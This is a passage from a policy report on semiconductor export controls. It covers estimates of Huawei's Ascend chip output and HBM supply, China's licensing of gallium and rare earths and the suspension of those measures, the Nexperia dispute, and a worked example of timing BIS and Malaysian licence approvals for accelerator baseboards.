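Chinese firms bought large amounts of foreign HBM before the control took effect. Epoch AI estimates the stock at roughly 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives SemiAnalysis's count of 11.4 million from Samsung alone. A 910C needs eight such stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, so the first figure is enough for 1.3 million chips and the second for 1.14 million. Either way, Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. The rule gave four weeks' notice, but stockpiling delayed its effect by almost two years.

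The obvious domestic replacement is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, cites people familiar with CXMT's plans who put its yield on HBM3E, the type in most current accelerators, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said that CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation. At a 25% yield, a maker has to start enough material for 4 million stacks to get a million good ones, compared with about 1.4 million at 70%.

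Huawei designed around its limited supply of HBM by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR, for reading requests, has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and probably uses a cheaper kind of memory than HBM. The 950DT, for writing answers and for training, has 4 terabytes per second and uses HBM. Other designers that have lost their HBM supplier could split a product in the same way if their customers run enough work that needs less memory bandwidth.

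### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of Huawei's output. It based the estimate on the memory supply, matching each source of memory to the chip that can use it.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from the 2024 stock | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
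| Ascend 950DT | Other foreign HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Only 16% of these Huawei chips contain Chinese HBM. Together, all the chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects 5.9 million chips from Nvidia, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could be as high as 6%.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but the breakdown is much less certain. Epoch AI calls its figure for the last source of HBM highly speculative. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic for 2026. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. CXMT was due to begin limited production of HBM3E only around the end of the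 year, and Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. If all 240,000 slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1.26 million units, equal to about 760,000 H100s. However, Downing also notes that Huawei is already shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it.

Other estimates of Chinese supply agree more closely than their methods justify:

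| Quantity | Estimates | How far they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend output in 2025 | SemiAnalysis 805,000; Epoch AI 800,000 | Less than 1%, but Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its other supply figures |
| Foreign HBM stock | Epoch AI 13 million stacks; SemiAnalysis 11.4 million from Samsung | 14%, partly because SemiAnalysis's count covers one supplier |
| CXMT's HBM production | The Information: small quantities by August; Reuters: limited production around the end of the year | Several months |
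| Rise in the 950DT's price | Reuters 20% to 50%; Inc. Russia 60% | Reported at different times |

The August report is The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. That report and Reuters's may both be right if CXMT made trial batches in the summer.

Prices are a useful check on supply because they don't depend on a model of the supply chain, and buyers wouldn't pay large increases if chips were plentiful. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*, relaying Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the reference price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, another Chinese designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei blamed a shortage of components.

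The new price also makes the 950DT worse value relative to Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 does 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar. At $37,000, the 950DT offers a little over half the B300's bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 does about 6 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

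### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slow chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 accelerators across 16 racks, while Nvidia's rack links 72. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192. According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's Eric Xu conceded that a single Ascend chip can't match Nvidia's but called the linked systems the most powerful in the world.

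On paper, Huawei's larger system can perform about 16,400 quadrillion low-precision operations per second. An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s can perform about 970 quadrillion, so Huawei needs 128 racks of accelerators to match 17 of Nvidia's. The extra racks use more electricity and floor space, need more optical links, and add parts that can fail.

Connecting thousands of chips is another difficulty. In Nvidia's rack, every accelerator can send data to any other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this across 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in groups of 64 and 1,024, with shared and possibly congested links between groups. The system works well only if software keeps the heaviest traffic inside a group, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers couldn't get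 a run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Linking many weaker chips to replace stronger ones also uses more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as the Ascend chips that use Chinese HBM. A company short of HBM therefore gets less computing power for training, where arithmetic matters most, if it spreads the memory over many slow processors. Generating answers is limited by memory bandwidth, and for that work the Ascend chips get about as much from each gigabyte as Nvidia's do.

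Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other from 2030. It is testing the method on phone chips, because two small dies are far more likely to both work. At the yields above, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, compared with little more than 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Epoch AI notes that US rules don't control most of the bonding machines used for stacking, which may be part of why Huawei chose this method.

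### Did the cut-off delay Chinese chips or speed up their replacement?

Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even as China tried to replace American technology faster. Three years later, there is evidence both that the United States has kept its advantage and that China has sped up its replacement of American technology.

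The argument that export rules have delayed China is based on comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. Huawei's best accelerator of 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, since the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to a chip that Nvidia released in late 2024. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

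The case for faster replacement rests on demand and investment. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate AI server sales in China. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecast of an even larger shift. Moore Threads raised money on the Shanghai stock exchange in December 2025, and its shares rose more than 400% on the first day, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter, Inc. Russia reports, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

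Market share is poor evidence for either side. If Chinese designers sell 1 million chips and Nvidia sells 9 million, the domestic share is 10%. If Nvidia's sales then fall to 100,000, the domestic share rises to 91% even though Chinese designers sell no more chips than before. Part of the recent rise happened this way, because both Washington's licences and Beijing's limits on the H200 have held down Nvidia's sales.

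Through 2026, the evidence on performance and volume favors delay. The evidence for delay is weaker after 2026, because so much depends on memory. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but it would be making between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026, and China's industry would no longer need foreign HBM.

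Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- Total computing power installed in China each year, from all sources. Replacement that only fills part of the space Nvidia left would show up as slower growth in the total, even while the domestic share rises.
- The lag in years between an Nvidia chip and a Chinese chip of equal speed in volume production, with Chinese dies and Chinese memory. The TSMC dies and the stockpiled HBM made the lag look shorter in 2025 than the domestic industry could have managed.
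- CXMT's yield. If it rises from 25% to near SK Hynix's 70% by 2028, the HBM control will have bought about four years. If it stays below 40%, Chinese designers will remain short of memory whatever SMIC can make.
- The dates and size of investments. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so the work may have started before the December control. BIS itself wrote in that rule that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades.

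Comparing accelerators with products that the controls affect less could show whether the controls sped up Chinese progress. One such product is ordinary memory, although the rules on chipmaking equipment hold that business back too. CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in The Standard's report on its HBM plans. If Chinese companies gained ground as quickly in ordinary memory and older chips, which customers could still buy abroad, as they did in accelerators, state support and cheap capital explain much of the progress. If accelerators moved faster after each cut-off, the controls probably pushed them.

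## Planning for export controls by other governments

American rules cut Chinese designers off from their foreign suppliers, and China restricts materials that plants in Taiwan, Japan and the United States need. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia have their own export rules. One chip programme can therefore need permission from several governments, and a licence from BIS doesn't replace any of the others.

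| What crosses a border | Whose permission it may need |
|---|---|
| Gallium, or magnets with dysprosium, leaving China | China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) |
| A lithography scanner leaving the Netherlands for a foundry in Asia | The Dutch government |
| A server leaving Taiwan | Taiwan's International Trade Administration |
| A server leaving Malaysia | Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry |
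| Any of these servers going to a Thai-owned data centre in Thailand | BIS |

### The materials China controls

China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium. It has required export licences for both since 1 August 2023. The first list had eight items containing gallium and six containing germanium, according to Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023). Later notices added other metals and several rare earths, elements that manufacturers use in small amounts for magnets, coatings and ceramics.

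| Material | Where chip plants and AI servers use it | Licence needed since |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Gallium nitride transistors in power supplies, gallium arsenide lasers in short optical links | August 2023 |
| Germanium | Silicon-germanium layers in advanced transistors, light detectors in optical modules, glass fibre | August 2023 |
| Antimony | Flame retardants in circuit boards and plastics | September 2024 |
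| Tungsten, indium | Metal contacts inside chips (tungsten), lasers for longer optical links (indium) | February 2025 |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in the motors of scanners and vacuum pumps; dysprosium also in ceramic capacitors | April 2025 |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines from plasma | April 2025 |

An accelerator's processor die contains very little of these materials. A shortage would first affect power supplies, optical modules and the machines in the foundry.

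The rare earth rules often don't cover finished electronics. MOFCOM has said that electronic components and products made by further processing of magnets don't need a licence, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. A server maker can therefore import Chinese cooling fans without a licence, while a Japanese company that buys Chinese magnets to build motors for etching machines depends on MOFCOM for licences.

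### How an application works

The Chinese exporter, not the foreign buyer, applies for the licence and gives MOFCOM the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and a statement from the end user of their intended use. The buyer promises not to change that use or pass the goods on without permission. A company that sells power chips to both server makers and armed forces may have trouble signing this statement, because China bans dual-use exports to American military users.

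The current procedure comes from a regulation that took effect in December 2024. It lets MOFCOM decide which technologies count as dual-use and which countries and end users may receive them, according to the introduction to *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on an application. Under the 2023 rules, the limit was 60 working days, or longer in exceptional cases, according to the law firm article published by Mondaq. Sixty working days is 12 weeks, plus any Chinese public holidays.

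The first weeks of the gallium and germanium rules give an idea of what to expect from a new licensing requirement. China exported 7.58 tons of gallium products in July 2023, the last month before licensing, 372.6% more than in June, according to Global Times (2023). In August it exported none. July's exports equaled nearly five months of exports at June's rate, so buyers who had stocked up during the four weeks' notice could wait for MOFCOM to start approving applications.

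Stocking these materials is cheap compared with stocking finished accelerators. For example, a maker of gallium nitride power chips that uses 100 kilograms of gallium a month would need about 280 kilograms to cover a 12-week wait. At $1,000 a kilogram, that would cost about $280,000. However, Chinese suppliers may not sell it that much at once, because MOFCOM can also ask why a buyer wants more than it uses.

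### What China claimed over goods made abroad

In October 2025 MOFCOM went much further. Its Notice 61 required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another, much as the EAR does for reexports. The notice covered goods on a list of rare earth metals, magnets and sputtering targets (the blocks of material from which chip plants deposit thin films). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) gives the three cases in English:

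- Foreign-made magnets and targets, and parts containing the magnets, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.
- Listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology.
- Listed goods that came from China in the first place.

CSET's translation limits the second case to goods that also use Chinese rare earths. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* and Pillsbury both apply it to goods made with Chinese technology, wherever the rare earths came from. Planning around the broader reading is safer.

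The 0.1% threshold, far below the 25% that the US normally uses, affects cheap parts much more than expensive machines. If dysprosium costs $500 a kilogram, a $400 replacement motor whose magnets contain 4 grams has $2 of dysprosium, or 0.5% of its value, and would need a Chinese licence. A $70 million scanner would have to contain 140 kilograms to reach the threshold. The rule would therefore have affected chip plants mainly through spare parts.

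It is less clear whether MOFCOM also meant to cover finished chips. The list doesn't include them, and a chip made using a sputtering target is not itself a sputtering target. But the notice came with a model declaration for suppliers to pass on to their customers, and that declaration applies the 0.1% test to any independently usable product made from a controlled item. CSET's introduction describes the controls as covering semiconductor and AI devices, which fits the declaration better than the list.

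MOFCOM would have refused most military licence applications. It would have reviewed others case by case if the goods were for logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs points out that these categories closely resemble those in US controls. The first category includes every foundry that makes current accelerators.

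Only the third case took effect, from 9 October 2025 until MOFCOM suspended the notice on 7 November. The first two were due to start on 1 December.

### The suspensions that ran out in November 2026

China suspended the October 2025 notices for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan. It also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamond, to the United States. When the suspensions ran out in November 2026, MOFCOM extended both by only two months.

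| Measure | First suspension ended | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Notices 55 to 58 (diamond, rare earth equipment, five more rare earths, batteries) | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 61 (goods made abroad) | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 62 (rare earth technology) | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, and stricter graphite checks | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

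The dates come from Pillsbury, 聯合新聞網's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The trade truce and BIS's suspension of its affiliates rule also end on the January date for the October notices.

Trade in the materials is still restricted. Exporters need the licences in the materials table, and American military users can't buy. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, made the same point in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Under the suspension, MOFCOM no longer starts its review of sales to American buyers from a presumption of refusal.

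American officials complain that supply is still short. On 6 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed China to keep its Busan promises at once, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026). The article also cites a think tank's estimate that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States had fallen by 75% in the year after the Busan agreement. The estimate is weak evidence because the article names neither the think tank nor its method, but it is a reason not to assume that supply is reliable when a ban is suspended.

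MOFCOM announced the first extension one day before the old suspension ended and the second three days before. Firms may get equally short notice in January. If MOFCOM lets Notice 61 resume without setting new dates, all three cases could apply from 11 January, because their original start dates have passed. A firm can prepare by asking its suppliers of motors, pumps and sputtering targets where their rare earths come from and what share of the value they make up. Suppliers would need these facts for the declaration anyway.

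### How Beijing answered the US rule

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November, during these extensions. The next day MOFCOM said it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. The rule came days before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen, according to Bloomberg's *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* in The Straits Times.

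Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the gallium and germanium suspension end on 27 November, but it extended the suspension on 24 November. On 30 November it announced that exports of advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) links this requirement to American restrictions on robots from July. By the start of December, China had not announced any control on chip materials in response to the November rule.

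The two-month extensions leave that option open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and a firm that needs Chinese gallium or magnets for the first half of 2027 has good reason to apply for licences before the January deadlines.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that sell for a few cents each. These are not AI chips, but server boards use similar parts, and the dispute over Nexperia is a clear recent example of two governments disrupting one chip supply chain.

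Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and has belonged to the Chinese group Wingtech since 2019. It made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments came from that plant (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

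1. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. It wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as chief executive.
2. On 4 October China banned exports of chips from Dongguan.
3. In late October the Dutch company stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not met its payment terms.
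4. In early November China began to grant exemptions, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

The Chinese ban stopped finished chips from leaving Dongguan, and the company's own dispute stopped new wafers from arriving, but the Dutch order itself didn't block any shipments.

Nexperia ships more than 100 billion parts a year and packages about 70% of them in Dongguan, so the ban held up about 1.35 billion a week, or nearly 7 billion over five weeks. Honda stopped production at a car plant in Mexico. Nexperia also packages chips in Malaysia and the Philippines, but if those plants made the other 30%, they would have had to more than triple their output to replace Dongguan.

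Finished chips began to move again after about five weeks, but the supply chain took much longer to recover. The Chinese business started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and Yicai reported in September 2026 that the business had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. The company itself hasn't recovered. The Dutch court's measures still deprive Wingtech of most of its voting rights, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026), and the court added restrictions in November 2026. A Dongguan court has barred several Nexperia entities and managers from selling the company's shares or assets.

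The court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority stake in the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion, partly for building a separate supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

Buyers now effectively have two suppliers called Nexperia. A Nexperia diode made from a Chinese wafer may need requalification even if its part number is unchanged. Buyers usually protect themselves against such a dispute by approving a second brand of the same simple part, which costs little if engineers do it while designing the board.

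### Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia

Taiwan requires permits to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. Its list follows the international control arrangements, which classify fast computers mainly by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. A firm therefore can't use a server's TPP to decide whether it needs a Taiwanese permit. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies, so a Taiwanese supplier may need its own government's permission to sell them materials or equipment that BIS doesn't control.

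Taiwan also limits what TSMC can make abroad. Officials said in late 2025 that the company's foreign plants had to stay two generations behind its best process at home. An American customer that wants TSMC's newest process in Arizona depends on the Taiwanese government as well as on TSMC's construction schedule.

The Dutch government has required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners since September 2023, and for some measuring and inspection machines since April 2025. The rules apply to exports outside the European Union, but in practice they target China. Foundries in Taiwan or Arizona mostly face extra paperwork. The rules limit how fast SMIC can add capacity for Huawei's accelerators and what ASML can do to service its machines in China.

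Malaysia announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. The rule is based on a clause of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act that requires shippers to give at least 30 days' notice when they know or suspect that goods not on the control list will go to a restricted use. The wording leaves unclear whether an Nvidia chip that TSMC made in Taiwan is "of US origin". Shippers should assume that it is, because Malaysia was trying to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

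The Malaysian rule applies to chips leaving the country and doesn't require a permit to import them. That may be partly why the trade minister couldn't tell parliament in December 2026 who was importing accelerators.

### A baseboard that needs two approvals

Suppose a Thai-owned cloud company orders baseboards with eight H100-class accelerators from a Taiwanese-owned plant in Penang. The company will run the boards in its own data centre, so License Exception ACM doesn't apply, and the plant needs both a BIS licence and a Malaysian permit.

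If BIS takes 135 days, the median for firms not focused on China in the CSIS survey, and Malaysia takes 30, the plant waits 135 days when it applies to both on the same day. It waits 165 days when it applies to Malaysia only after BIS approves. The table shows how long the data centre would go without boards under each plan.

| Plan | Approvals still needed | Both applications at once | One after the other |
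|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | BIS, Malaysia | 135 days | 165 days |
| 60 days' stock in a private Thai warehouse | BIS | 135 | 135 |
| 60 days' stock already at the data centre | BIS, Malaysia | 75 | 105 |
| Second plant in Taiwan | BIS, possibly Taiwan | 135 | 135 |
| Redesign with a chip below the US thresholds | Possibly Malaysia | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 |

Keeping boards in the Thai warehouse doesn't shorten the wait for a BIS licence, because ACM covers storing them there but not handing them to the cloud company. Stock helps only if the user already holds it lawfully, so the first licence application should include the extra boards as well as the spares.

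Using a second plant outside Malaysia avoids the need for a Malaysian permit but not for an American licence, because the US requirement depends on the chip and its destination. A second source would help much more against a Chinese control on gallium or magnets, which depends on where the material comes from, provided a supplier outside China has any to sell.

Redesign is the only plan in the table that avoids the US licence, but it is expensive. The cloud company would need about 53 chips like Nvidia's H20 to match the TPP of the eight accelerators on one board. It would also have to check that BIS hadn't imposed a separate licence requirement on the chip, as it did for H20 exports to China.

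If BIS refuses the licence, neither the warehouse nor the Taiwanese plant can be used to supply this customer. Before building the boards, the plant should identify another possible buyer, preferably in a country where the sale needs no US licence.
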